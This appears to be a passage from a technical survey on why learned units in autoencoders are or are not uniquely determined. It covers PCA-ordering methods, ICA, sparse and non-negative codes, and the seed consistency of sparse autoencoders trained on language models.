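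A fixed table of counts can weight the interaction between units i and j, because they appear together in every term from the larger of i and j up to k. The sum therefore needs no separate reconstruction for each term and takes about as much computation as the plain loss. Oftadeh and colleagues prove that every local minimum of their loss is global and every critical point is also a critical point of the plain loss. Among the codes that capture the whole principal subspace, only those whose units each represent one principal direction remain critical points, and those in the wrong order are saddles. A mixed code such as the turned one has a nonzero gradient, so gradient descent moves away from it immediately. The result again assumes distinct eigenvalues, and it does not determine the scale of each decoder column.

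### Units with different costs

Bao and colleagues give each unit its own weight-decay penalty, with γ1 < γ2 < … < γk. The loss is the average reconstruction error plus, for each unit i, γi times the sum of the squared lengths of its encoder and decoder weights. A rotation still preserves the total squared length, but it moves some of that length from units with smaller penalties to units with larger ones.

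The arrangement with the lowest objective follows from the calculation for equal decay. If a unit with penalty γ represents a direction with variance λ, the best squared weight is 1 − γ/λ, and the unit contributes 2γ − γ²/λ to the objective. In the running example, suppose the penalties are 0.5 and 1. If x1 gets the lighter penalty, the contributions are 0.97 for x1 and 1.75 for x2, and adding the lost variance of 1 gives 3.72. If x2 gets it instead, the contributions are 0.94 for x2 and 1.89 for x1, and the total, again including the lost variance, is 3.83. The direction with more variance keeps larger weights after shrinkage, so the objective is lower when that direction gets the lighter penalty.

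Bao and colleagues prove that this holds in general, provided that the penalties and the retained variances are all distinct and the largest penalty is smaller than the smallest retained variance. Their proof rotates two units at a time, which leaves the reconstruction error constant while the penalty varies as a cosine of twice the angle. A critical point must be at a peak or a trough of this curve, or the curve must be flat, and in each case the two units' weight vectors are orthogonal. At a minimum, the unit with the lighter penalty must also have the longer weight vector. Every local minimum is global and has the principal directions in order, and the minima differ only in sign.

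This preference is weak. A code turned by 45 degrees, with the best possible lengths for its weights, scores 3.80, only 0.07 worse than the aligned code. Halving both penalties cuts this difference to a quarter of its size, because the difference depends on both the inequality between the penalties and the inequality in shrinkage, and each is proportional to the size of the penalties. Raising the penalties strengthens the preference, but the network drops a direction once the penalty on it exceeds its variance.

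Linear variational autoencoders fix the axes without ranking the units. A variational autoencoder adds Gaussian noise, usually independent across units, to each code before decoding it. Its objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes noisy codes that stray from a standard Gaussian distribution. According to Bao and colleagues, James Lucas and colleagues showed in 2019 that a linear network of this type can learn the principal axes. That same year, Michal Rolínek and colleagues described a similar tendency in nonlinear variational autoencoders and called it an accident.

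Tipping and Bishop's probabilistic model explains the effect, even though its aligned and turned decoders fit the data equally well. Given an input, the hidden variables remain uncertain. With the aligned decoder, their uncertainties are independent, with variances of 1/9 and 1/4, and independent noise can match them exactly. With the turned decoder, the uncertainties have a correlation of about −0.38, which independent noise cannot reproduce. This mismatch lowers the objective by 0.08 nats per data point (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). The axes therefore come from the assumption that the noise is independent, which designers usually make for convenience.

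Bao and colleagues connect this to weight decay. At the best noise level, the objective acts on the decoder like a decay that is stronger for units with shorter decoder weights. In the example, the strengths are in the ratio 1/9 to 1/4. Because the decay depends on what each unit has already learned and not on its index, either unit can become the strong one, so the order remains arbitrary.

All three codes in the next table have the same reconstruction error when the weights have the same lengths. For weight decay, the table uses the best lengths for each arrangement.

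| Objective | Aligned | Turned by 45 degrees | Order swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction error alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested dropout, equal cut-offs | 3 | 4.25 | 5.5 |
| Weight decay of 0.5 and 1 | 3.72 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Linear variational autoencoder, nats below the best | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

### Units that keep turning after the error has settled

Even when the loss has its minimum in the right place, training may not reach it in a reasonable time. Bao and colleagues picture the loss as a circular valley with steep sides and an almost level floor. Gradient descent quickly drops into the valley, where the network has found the principal subspace, then moves slowly along the floor towards the right rotation. This slow movement barely changes the loss and does not change the reconstruction error of the full code at all. Someone who stops training when the error curve flattens will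 therefore have the right subspace but the wrong units, and can't tell this from the curve.

The condition number measures the problem. It is the largest curvature of the loss at the minimum divided by the smallest. The largest curvature limits the step size, and an error along the flattest direction then takes about as many steps as the condition number to fall to 37% of its initial value. For nested dropout, averaged over the cut-offs, Bao and colleagues show that the condition number is at least

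8λ1(k − 1)²/(λ1 − λk).

With extreme eigenvalues of 9 and 4, the bound is 14.4 for two units and about 5,200 for 20. These figures assume the best cut-off probabilities, and choosing those requires knowing the eigenvalues in advance. With two equally likely cut-offs, the same calculation gives at least 28.8.

For unequal weight decay, their general bound is zero with two units, which is uninformative. Comparing the curvatures directly for penalties of 0.5 and 1 gives a condition number of at least 296, about ten times the figure for nested dropout. Better penalties are hard to find. Bao and colleagues calculated the penalties that minimize the condition number for MNIST with 20 units, and found that these slowed early training considerably because they suit only weights already close to the solution.

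In one experiment, six kinds of linear network with 20 units were trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images, using all the images at every step. The learning rate of each was tuned so that the units aligned with the principal components as fast as possible. With Nesterov momentum, a form of gradient descent that carries over part of the previous step, the units aligned slowly under both nested dropout and unequal weight decay, especially under unequal weight decay. When nested dropout uses random cut-offs, the noise from the draws also prevents the network from settling exactly on the principal subspace.

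In a second experiment, Bao and colleagues varied the number of units from 2 to 500, using 5,000 artificial data points with 1,000 coordinates each and evenly spaced singular values. They counted the passes through the data until the alignment distance fell to 0.3. Networks with two units often meet this target by chance, but those with 20 or more do not. Both unequal decay and averaged nested dropout slowed sharply as the number of units grew, and with many units they failed to reach the target within 50,000 passes. Adam sped up both methods, but the large networks still missed the target.

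The delay comes from the size of the force that turns the units, which is small in these objectives. Bao and colleagues therefore add a turning force to gradient descent directly. Their rotation-augmented gradient takes the usual step on the plain reconstruction loss and also changes the weights by

W1 → (I + ηA)W1 and W2 → W2(I − ηA).

A is half the covariance matrix of the code, with the diagonal set to zero and the sign of every entry below the diagonal reversed. In the turned code, the covariance between the two units is 2.5, so A has 1.25 above the diagonal and −1.25 below it. Unit 1's weight vector moves towards w2 at a rate of 1.25, and unit 2's moves away from w1 at the same rate, so both turn together towards x1 and x2. The decoder turns by the same amount, so the product W2W1 and the reconstruction don't change in the limit of small steps. The turning stops when the units' activities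 are uncorrelated.

The rotation-augmented gradient resembles Sanger's rule, which also turns unit 1 in proportion to the covariance, but Sanger's correction can disturb the reconstruction. Near the aligned code in the example, the rotation-augmented gradient shrinks an error in the angle at a rate of 2.5. Gradient descent with unequal decay and the same step size shrinks it at 0.11, more than 20 times slower. In the experiments, the rotation-augmented gradient aligned the units faster on MNIST and worked much better with large numbers of units.

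Bao and colleagues prove that, once the network has found the subspace, the turning force drives the units to the principal directions in some order. Only the correct order is stable, because a small disturbance of any other order grows. The turning force is not the gradient of any loss, so the order of the units comes from the update rule, and anyone who examined only the loss would conclude that the units were arbitrary.

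If only the principal directions of a linear network are needed, it is simpler to stop training when the subspace has settled and apply PCA to the activities. If the encoder has orthonormal rows, this gives the same answer as the slow methods in one step. The slow methods matter when the units must end up aligned with the principal directions, or as a model for nonlinear networks, where no such shortcut exists.

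### Ordered units in nonlinear networks

Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, extended Sanger's idea to networks with one hidden layer of nonlinear units. Their truncated version of gradient descent updates the decoder weights of unit i using the error that remains when only units 1 to i contribute to the reconstruction. They tested it on artificial data whose principal directions were sine waves. The first unit learned a mixture of waves with ordinary training but the leading wave with truncated training, and the final error was the same. The error sometimes rose temporarily during truncated training, because the truncated updates do not follow the gradient of the full reconstruction error.

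They also trained networks with 64 units on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. Using all 64 units, the two methods produced similar reconstructions of a sweatshirt. Using only the first five, the truncated network still produced something close to the sweatshirt, while the ordinary network's reconstruction also showed traces of trousers.

These nonlinear networks behave almost linearly. Refinetti and Goldt show that units with an S-shaped response reach the reconstruction error of PCA by shrinking their encoder weights and enlarging their decoder weights. The small encoder weights keep each unit's input in the middle of the S, where the curve is almost straight. Rectified units reach nearly the same error by developing large positive biases, which keep them on the straight part of their response. Truncation therefore recovers ordinary principal directions here, and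 the experiment does not show what the order of the units would mean in a network that relies on its nonlinearity.

During ordinary training, these networks also learn the principal directions one at a time, starting with the one that has the most variance, and the error falls in a step as each is learned. But at each stage the network has learned a rotation of the directions found so far, so the order of learning does not assign one direction to each unit.

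In a deep nonlinear autoencoder, a unit's variance may carry little information about the data, because the network can change that variance arbitrarily by stretching the unit's activity in the encoder and compressing it again in the decoder. In *PCAE*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the remedies for linear networks fail for this reason. They also object to adding up the errors of all the shortened codes, because a nonlinear decoder must run once for each code and the large errors of the shortest codes dominate the sum. With 64 units trained on photographs of faces, one pass through the data took 204 seconds with such a sum and 9 seconds with their method. Nested dropout avoids the repeated decoder runs by drawing one cut-off at a time, but its updates are noisier.

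Their principal component autoencoder adds two terms to the reconstruction error. The first makes distances between codes match distances between inputs. It measures the latter along the curved surface on which the data lie, as one would measure a journey over a hill and not through it. Codes that satisfy this condition can differ only by shifts, rotations and reflections. The second term is a weighted sum of the units' variances,

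γ1 Var(z1) + γ2 Var(z2) + …,

with weights that increase from unit to unit. It removes the rotations. For linear codes that keep all three coordinates of the running example, with weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the aligned code scores 4.5 + 4 + 1.5 = 10. Turning the first two units by 45 degrees raises the score to 11.25. Zhan and colleagues prove that the weights must merely stay below 2 for the pull towards small variances not to distort the distances. The proof needs a surface that can be flattened without distortion, and many cannot: no map of a sphere preserves every distance.

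They tested the method on two sets of artificial images, one with 4 varying factors and the other with 5, such as position, size and colour. The networks had 16 units, and the test counted how many leading units were needed to reach 99% of the variance. The count matched the number of factors in every run. A network trained on the sum of shortened codes gave averages of 7.4 and 6.2. Both added terms were necessary. Without the distance term the method's counts rose to 12.8 and 14.4, and without the variance term to 9.8 and 10.

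The counts show that the leading units together hold the right amount of variation, but not that one unit represents position and another represents size. Rotating the four leading units among themselves would leave their total variance unchanged, so the count can be correct even if the units are thoroughly mixed.

### When order by variance is the wrong order

The linear methods that rank units all find the principal directions, and whether these directions mean anything depends on the data. If the turned decoder of the probabilistic model describes how the data in the running example arose, then, apart from noise, the sum of the two causes determines x1 and their difference determines x2. Each method will then assign the sum to unit 1 and the difference to unit 2 in every training run, but this consistency is not evidence that either unit corresponds to a cause.

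The order also depends on the scale used to measure each input. Halving the unit of measurement for x2 doubles all its values and raises its variance from 4 to 16, so unit 1 then represents x2, even though the objects being measured have not changed.

The methods stop working when two variances are equal. If x1 and x2 both had a variance of 4, the covariance of the two units' activities would be zero at every angle, so neither Sanger's rule nor the rotation-augmented gradient would turn the units. Unit 1 would capture a variance of 4 in any direction in the plane, so no direction would be better than another under nested dropout. Unequal decay would still make one unit's weight vector longer than the other's, but the two vectors could point anywhere in the plane as long as they stayed at right angles.

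Nearly equal variances are almost as bad. With variances of 4.1 and 4, the bound on the condition number of nested dropout for two units rises from 14.4 to 328. Training longer may not help either. In a sample of 1,000 Gaussian points, the estimate of a variance near 4 has a standard error of about 0.18, which is larger than the gap, so a new sample can give different axes. Whitening, a common preprocessing step that rescales every principal direction to a variance of 1, removes the gaps altogether, so the directions can no longer be ordered by variance.

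## Fixing the units by sparsity, non-negativity and independence

To whiten the running example, we divide x1 by 3 and x2 by 2. The covariance matrix is then the identity, and it stays the identity under every rotation Q because QIQᵀ = I. If the data are Gaussian, no property of the whitened data can fix the units. The distribution of non-Gaussian data may change under rotation, and an objective sensitive to that change can fix the units.

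### Statistics that rotation changes

Suppose two independent sources s1 and s2 each have variance 1 and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. A Laplace variable has a kurtosis of 6, so its excess kurtosis, the amount above the Gaussian value of 3, is 3. A mixture as1 + bs2 with a² + b² = 1 has an excess kurtosis of 3(a⁴ + b⁴). This is 3 for a unit that copies one source. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees from the sources, a⁴ and b⁴ are both 1/4, and each unit has an excess kurtosis of only 1.5. An equal mixture of ten such sources would have 0.3, because sums of many independent variables approach a Gaussian. One can therefore look for these sources by rotating the axes until the units' activities are as far from Gaussian as possible.

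Sparsity gives a different criterion. Suppose exactly one of two sources is active for each input, with the value 1 or −1, and all four cases are equally likely. If the units' axes are rotated from the sources by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, their squared activities always sum to 1, but their absolute activities sum to cos θ + sin θ. This second sum is 1 when each unit copies one source and rises to a maximum of √2 at 45 degrees, so a penalty on the sum of absolute activities favours the aligned code.

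On these data, a search for sparsity finds the aligned units, while a search for independence finds the units turned by 45 degrees. The aligned units are not independent, since one is inactive whenever the other is active. After the turn, each unit's activity is 0.71 or −0.71, and all four combinations of signs are equally likely, so the turned units are independent. We can't tell from the data which pair is real, because that depends on whether the process behind them had two independent causes or two causes of which only one was active at a time.

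### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data have the form x = W2s, where the sources in s are independent. Forré (2026) points out in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that one can always reorder the sources, or multiply a source by a nonzero constant and divide its decoder column by the same constant. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that these are the only ambiguities if W2 is invertible and at most one source is Gaussian. Any linear code with independent units then consists of the sources themselves, up to order, scale and sign.

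The first step is to whiten the data, which leaves only a rotation unknown. If the sources have variance 1, the data have covariance W2W2ᵀ. A whitening matrix V turns this covariance into the identity, so VW2(VW2)ᵀ = I and VW2 is orthogonal. The whitened data are therefore the sources rotated by VW2.

Independence determines the rotation through a theorem that Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich proved separately in the early 1950s. If two linear mixtures of independent variables are independent, every variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. So if a rotated code has independent units, each non-Gaussian source appears in only one of them. Since the rows and columns of a rotation have length one, that unit contains nothing else. A single Gaussian source must then be alone in the remaining unit. But if there are two Gaussian sources with variance 1, any rotation can mix them across the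 last two units and leave those units independent, because their joint density depends only on the squared distance from the origin, s1² + s2², which rotation doesn't change.

The running example shows what ICA adds to PCA. Suppose that two Laplace sources produced the first two coordinates as follows:

x1 = 3(s1 + s2)/√2 and x2 = 2(s2 − s1)/√2.

The variances are 9 and 4 and the covariance is 0, as before, so PCA returns x1 and x2, each of which mixes both sources equally. Whitening divides them by their standard deviations, 3 and 2. The whitened coordinates each have an excess kurtosis of 1.5, and rotating them by 45 degrees raises it to 3 and recovers s1 and s2. The decoder columns of the two sources are 67 degrees apart, so no method that requires orthogonal weight vectors could have found them directly.

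As Forré notes, the theorem requires non-Gaussian sources, but their excess kurtosis may be zero. If it is zero, the data still determine the axes, but a search based on kurtosis would not find them. The sources also remain identifiable under added Gaussian noise, even if the noise is correlated across the inputs, provided that the decoder's columns are linearly independent and no source can be written as another variable plus independent Gaussian noise. This condition on the sources is stronger than non-Gaussianity, but Laplace sources satisfy it.

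### Nonlinear Hebbian rules

The plain Hebbian rule cannot find independent sources in whitened data. Its average step is Cw, which equals w when C is the identity, so it lengthens the weight vector without turning it. Suppose instead that the synapses respond to the cube of the unit's activity:

Δw = ηz³x,

followed by a rescaling of w to length one. The average of z³x is a quarter of the gradient of the average of z⁴, so this rule climbs towards high kurtosis. With two Laplace sources and a weight vector at an angle θ to the first, the average equation is

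dθ/dt = −0.75 sin 4θ.

The unit settles at 0 or 90 degrees, where it copies one source. The equilibrium at 45 degrees is unstable. For uniform sources, which have an excess kurtosis of −1.2, the right-hand side becomes +0.3 sin 4θ, so the same rule makes the unit settle at 45 degrees, on an equal mixture. The nonlinearity must therefore suit the sources. Forré derives the exact condition for the correct solution to be stable under one common learning algorithm, and shows that if the nonlinearity matches the source distributions, the solution is stable exactly when the sources are identifiable.

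Nonlinear PCA extends this idea to several units by reconstructing the input from Wᵀh(Wx), where h is a nonlinear function such as an S-shaped curve. But it requires whitened inputs, and whitening discards the variances. Kanavati and colleagues trace the problem to the scale of the units. An S-shaped curve flattens an activity of 3 but hardly changes one of 0.3, so the nonlinearity affects strong and weak units differently. Their method, σ-PCA, divides each unit's activity by its standard deviation before applying the nonlinearity, and relies mainly on the encoder's part of the gradient.

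This version works on unwhitened data. It can reduce the number of dimensions, order the units by variance, and separate directions of equal variance if the activities along them are independent and non-Gaussian. But the weight vectors remain orthogonal, so for sources whose decoder columns are 67 degrees apart, Kanavati and colleagues need to rotate, rescale and rotate again. Nonlinear PCA can perform either rotation.

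### Sparse codes

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a network on small patches of natural photographs with an objective of the form

‖x − W2z‖² + γ(S(z1) + … + S(zk)),

where S is a function such as the absolute value that penalizes many moderate activities more than a few large ones. The decoder columns need a limit on their length, because the network could otherwise shrink every activity and enlarge the decoder to compensate. For each patch, the network searches for the code with the lowest total cost, so the code is a nonlinear function of the input although the decoder is linear. If S is the absolute value, the only linear changes that preserve the penalty for every code are reordering and sign flips.

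PCA on such patches gives patterns that look like sine waves and extend across the whole patch. In natural images, the correlation between two pixels depends mainly on the distance between them rather than their position in the patch, so the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are approximately waves. Olshausen and Field's decoder columns were instead short stripes at particular positions and angles, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Representing an edge at one position takes many waves but only a few short stripes. Reconstruction therefore predicts stripe detectors when combined with a sparsity penalty, but not on its own.

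A sparsity penalty can select a basis even when the data don't have sparse sources. The next table gives the average sum of the absolute activities of two units for several kinds of data. In the aligned code, each unit copies one source or, for Gaussian data, one coordinate.

| Data | Aligned | Turned by 45 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One source active at a time, at 1 or −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Independent Laplace, variance 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
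| Gaussian, variance 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Gaussian, variances 9 and 4 | 3.99 | 4.07 |
| Independent uniform, variance 1 | 1.73 | 1.63 |

The penalty selects the principal directions of Gaussian data with variances of 9 and 4, even though such data have no sparse sources. This happens because, for the same total variance, unequal standard deviations have a smaller sum than equal ones. For uniform sources, the penalty is lowest for the axes that mix the sources equally. Plotting two units' activities against each other, as Thurstone did, would reveal both cases, because only sparse sources produce streaks along the axes.

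### Non-negative codes

A firing rate cannot be negative, and this constraint can determine the units without any measure of sparsity. Mark Plumbley showed in 2003 that one only needs to whiten the data without subtracting its average, then find a rotation that makes every activity non-negative. This works if the sources are independent and non-negative, and each takes values arbitrarily close to zero.

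Suppose a rotation has a negative entry, so that some unit receives a source with a negative weight. Sometimes that source is large while all the others are close to zero, and the unit's activity is then negative. A rotation that keeps every activity non-negative therefore has no negative entries. Its rows must also be at right angles to each other, which is possible without negative entries only if no source appears in two rows, so each unit copies exactly one source.

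The condition about zero is necessary. If two sources are uniform between 1 and 2, rotating the code by up to 26.6 degrees in either direction keeps both activities non-negative, so the constraint allows a range of codes.

James Whittington and colleagues (2023) showed that linear networks with non-negative activities and an energy penalty on the squares of activities and weights tend to give independent factors separate units. Consider two factors that vary uniformly and independently between −1 and 1. A unit that represents one factor must add a constant of at least 1 to keep its activity non-negative. With a constant of 1, its average squared activity is the variance, 1/3, plus the squared constant, 1, so two units total 2.67. If the units' axes are instead rotated by 45 degrees, each unit mixes both factors, and its activity before the constant is added can fall to −√2 when both factors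 reach their extremes together. The constant must then be at least √2, which raises the total to at least 4.67.

When |s1| + |s2| never exceeds 1, the possible values of the two factors form a diamond instead of a square, and the rotated code, which mixes the factors, has a lower penalty. Whether mixing helps therefore depends on which values the factors can take together, as well as on their correlation.

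*Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) combines the subspace rule with non-negative weights and rescales the activities in each layer to between 0 and 1. General rotations are then no longer symmetries, because they make some weights negative. The experiments measured how much information the codes retained about sounds and videos, but did not test whether separate runs reach the same units. A non-negative network can still have many equally good arrangements, as in the place-cell model of Qin and colleagues.

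### Nonlinear encoders bring the freedom back

ICA relies on the mixing being linear. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that without this restriction, independence cannot determine the units, whatever the distribution of the sources. Their proof replaces each source with a Gaussian variable at the same percentile, rotates these Gaussians, which leaves them independent, and then converts them back to the original distributions by percentile. Suppose two sources are at their 90th and 50th percentiles. The corresponding Gaussian values are 1.28 and 0. Rotating them by 45 degrees makes both 0.91, which puts both new variables at the 82nd percentile. The new variables are independent and have the same distributions as the sources, but each depends on both sources.

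A decoder that first undoes this scrambling generates exactly the same data. The two models therefore score the same on any objective that depends only on the data distribution and the independence of the hidden variables. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using several objectives designed to give each factor its own unit. The random seed and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of objective.

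Avoiding this result requires restricting the decoder or assuming more about the hidden variables. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) requires that small changes in different hidden variables move the output in perpendicular directions. This leaves only one constant rotation undetermined, and assuming that the hidden variables are non-Gaussian then fixes it, as in linear ICA.

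Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, proves a symmetry-breaking theorem for a different class of models. The hidden variables follow a mixture of several Gaussians. The decoder is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the hidden space into regions and applies its own linear map and shift in each, as a network of rectified units does. The theorem has three conditions:

- The only affine map (a linear map plus a shift) that leaves the mixture unchanged is the identity.
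- For every piece of the decoder, there is a boundary in the data space at which that piece alone starts or stops contributing.
- Passing each Gaussian through each piece produces Gaussians that all differ from one another.

Any other model of this kind that generates the same data and meets the third condition must then have the same decoder, up to a single affine change of the hidden variables.

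An affine change can still be a rotation, so this does not yet fix the units. To rule out rotations, the Gaussians in both models must have diagonal covariance matrices, and each model must contain two Gaussians for which the ratio of one's variance to the other's is different for every coordinate. Suppose one Gaussian has variances 1 and 1 and another has 4 and 1. The first has circular contours and allows any rotation, but the second has elliptical contours, which fix the axes. Whitening could make either one circular, but not both at once. The units are then determined except for their order, scale and shift.

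One of Wu's examples shows why the mixture must have no symmetry. The hidden variable is drawn from an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −2 and 2. One decoder copies the hidden variable, and another copies it but reverses its sign between −1 and 1. Because the mixture is symmetric about zero, both decoders generate the same data distribution. With unequal parts, the distributions would differ, so the decoders could be told apart, though this might take a very large sample. In a simulated family of models, the number of samples needed to tell the right decoder from a rival rose from 29 to 29,211 as the mixture became closer to symmetric.

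The theorem also requires as many hidden variables as observed ones, and it applies to exact distributions, not to the solutions that training finds. No general theory yet covers other distributions and decoders.

### More units than dimensions

Comon's theorem assumes that the number of units does not exceed the number of inputs. With more units, even a known decoder may not determine the code. Suppose a decoder for two inputs has the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.41) both reconstruct the point (1, 1). If only one unit may be active, (0, 0, 1.41) is the only possible code.

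*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) states the general condition for each point to have a unique code, using the spark of the decoder, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. If at most m units are active at a time, the spark must exceed 2m. Two different codes for the same point would differ in at most 2m places, so their difference would give a linear dependence among at most 2m columns, which the condition rules out. Determining the decoder itself also requires data in which enough different combinations of units are active, because a single data point barely constrains the decoder even when the spark condition holds.

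### Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds

Sparse autoencoders apply these ideas to language models. They reconstruct the model's internal activations from a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will represent one feature that the model uses, with the unit's decoder column giving the feature's direction. Some versions penalize the sum of the activities (an L1 penalty), while TopK versions keep the k largest activities and set the rest to zero. The decoder columns normally have length one, so reordering the units is the only obvious symmetry of the objective, and in theory the features appear well determined.

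In practice, sparsity only partly fixes the units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched the units of the two networks one to one, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same unit in the other network. With 32,768 units trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, the networks shared 42% of their features. With 131,000 units on a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. Among nine networks trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one network appeared in none of the others.

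Many of the unshared features were easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automatic test. Its partner in the other network was active on fragments of longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the objective. A sparse autoencoder has few exact symmetries, but its training can end at many separate solutions. This differs from the linear autoencoder, which has a continuous set of equally good solutions and no poor local minima.

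*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each feature reappears in other networks. The study trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 units, on the residual stream of the language model GPT-2, which is the vector the model carries from layer to layer. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other networks. The paper calls a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The figures depend strongly on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. In the table, JumpReLU learns a separate activity threshold for each unit, and HierarchicalTopK trains one network to work with several values of k.

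| Method | Active units | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Among these four, the methods that reconstruct the activations better have fewer stable features. Longer training makes more features stable, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after training on ten times as much data.

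The unstable features affect the language model's predictions less than the stable ones do. Removing them changed the predictions only slightly, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. Descriptions of the unstable features also tended to mention fragments of words, whereas those of stable features more often mentioned phrases or meanings.

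However, the unstable features of each network together span a similar subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the networks often find the same subspace but represent it with different bases, as linear autoencoders do. They tested this on artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 features, eight of them active at a time. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The networks recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs. The spark condition fails here because it requires a spark above 16, while any three arrows in a plane are linearly dependent, which limits the spark to 3.

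The evidence is weaker for GPT-2. The unstable features have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Even a random subspace of that size would capture 60% of the variance of evenly spread directions, so some overlap between networks is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this mechanism explains every unstable feature.

Repeated training can also help. Researchers pooled the features of several networks, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new autoencoder starting from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder and had many more stable features.

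### Ordered sparse autoencoders

Wang and colleagues try to make the features consistent by also fixing their order. Their ordered sparse autoencoder applies nested dropout to a TopK code, so for every cut-off ℓ, the network must reconstruct the activations using only the active units among the first ℓ. The earlier Matryoshka autoencoders used only a few cut-offs, which leaves the units between two cut-offs interchangeable.

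The paper claims that if the data come from a decoder that satisfies the spark condition, with non-negative activities and features sorted by how often they are active, every global minimum of the objective recovers the features in that order. The first step of the proof is that a minimum of the average error over cut-offs also minimizes the error of the full code. This is true for PCA, because one code is best at every cut-off, but it can fail for sparse codes.

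Suppose that the inputs have length one and lie equally often along two directions 60 degrees apart, and that only one unit may be active at a time. If the units match the true features, the error is zero when training keeps both units, but averages 0.5 when it keeps only unit 1, because half of the inputs are then lost completely. If unit 1 instead points halfway between the two directions and represents every input, the error is 0.25 at both cut-offs. This solution is better if training keeps only unit 1 more than half of the time. The units may also not be ordered by frequency, since a rare but strong feature can reduce the error more than a frequent but weak one. The guarantee therefore needs further conditions on the cut-offs and the strengths of the features.

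The method still helped on artificial data with 80 dimensions and 100 features, five of them active at a time. Wang and colleagues measure consistency with the average cosine similarity of the best-matched decoder columns, and they measure order with a rank correlation. Both equal 1 when recovery is perfect.

| Comparison | Ordinary TopK | Ordered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency between seeds | 0.57 | 0.66 |
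| Consistency with the true features | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Agreement with the true order | 0.02 | 0.73 |

The results on language models were mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 units, the order of the features varied less between seeds in the ordered network than in Matryoshka autoencoders. Its first thousand or so features were also more consistent, but over all units it was less consistent than its competitors. It also reconstructed the activations slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared the networks at stages of training where their errors were similar. The pattern was the same on Pythia 70M with two collections of text.

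### Controls with random networks

If a sparse autoencoder reveals what a language model has learned, it should give different results for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had another language model describe 100 units from each. A description scored well if the describing model could use it to identify which words had activated the unit.

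In many settings, especially with the larger models, units from random networks scored about as well as units from trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network still produces similar activations each time it receives the same word, and the sparse autoencoder can recover this regularity in the text. A good description therefore shows that a unit responds to something recognizable, but not that the language model learned to represent it.

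Two other measurements did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues found that units from later layers responded to a wider variety of words in trained models, whereas in random models they still responded to only one or a few. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their comparison of seeds on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the proportion of stable features fell sharply, although many of the units still had convincing descriptions.

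## How nonlinearities and optimizers give a network preferred axes

Like a sparsity penalty or a ranking of the units, nonlinearities and optimizers can treat the units' own axes differently from rotated ones, but this effect is usually unplanned. Most nonlinearities act on one unit at a time, and many popular optimizers scale each weight's update separately.

### A rotation that the next layer cannot undo

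In a linear autoencoder, the decoder can undo any rotation of the code because nothing comes between the encoder and decoder matrices. Most networks insert a nonlinearity there, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero. Rotating before ReLU can give a different result from rotating after it. For example, ReLU(1, −1) = (1, 0), and turning this by 45 degrees, with the formulas for u1 and u2 from the running example, gives (0.71, 0.71). Turning (1, −1) first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

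The next layer cannot compensate for the rotation by using a different matrix. For example, ReLU maps the point (−1, 1) to (0, 1). Rotating the point first gives (−1.41, 0), which ReLU maps to (0, 0). Every matrix maps (0, 0) to itself, so no matrix in the next layer can recover (0, 1).

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes the next layer can undo. For ReLU, these are the invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies

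ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x.

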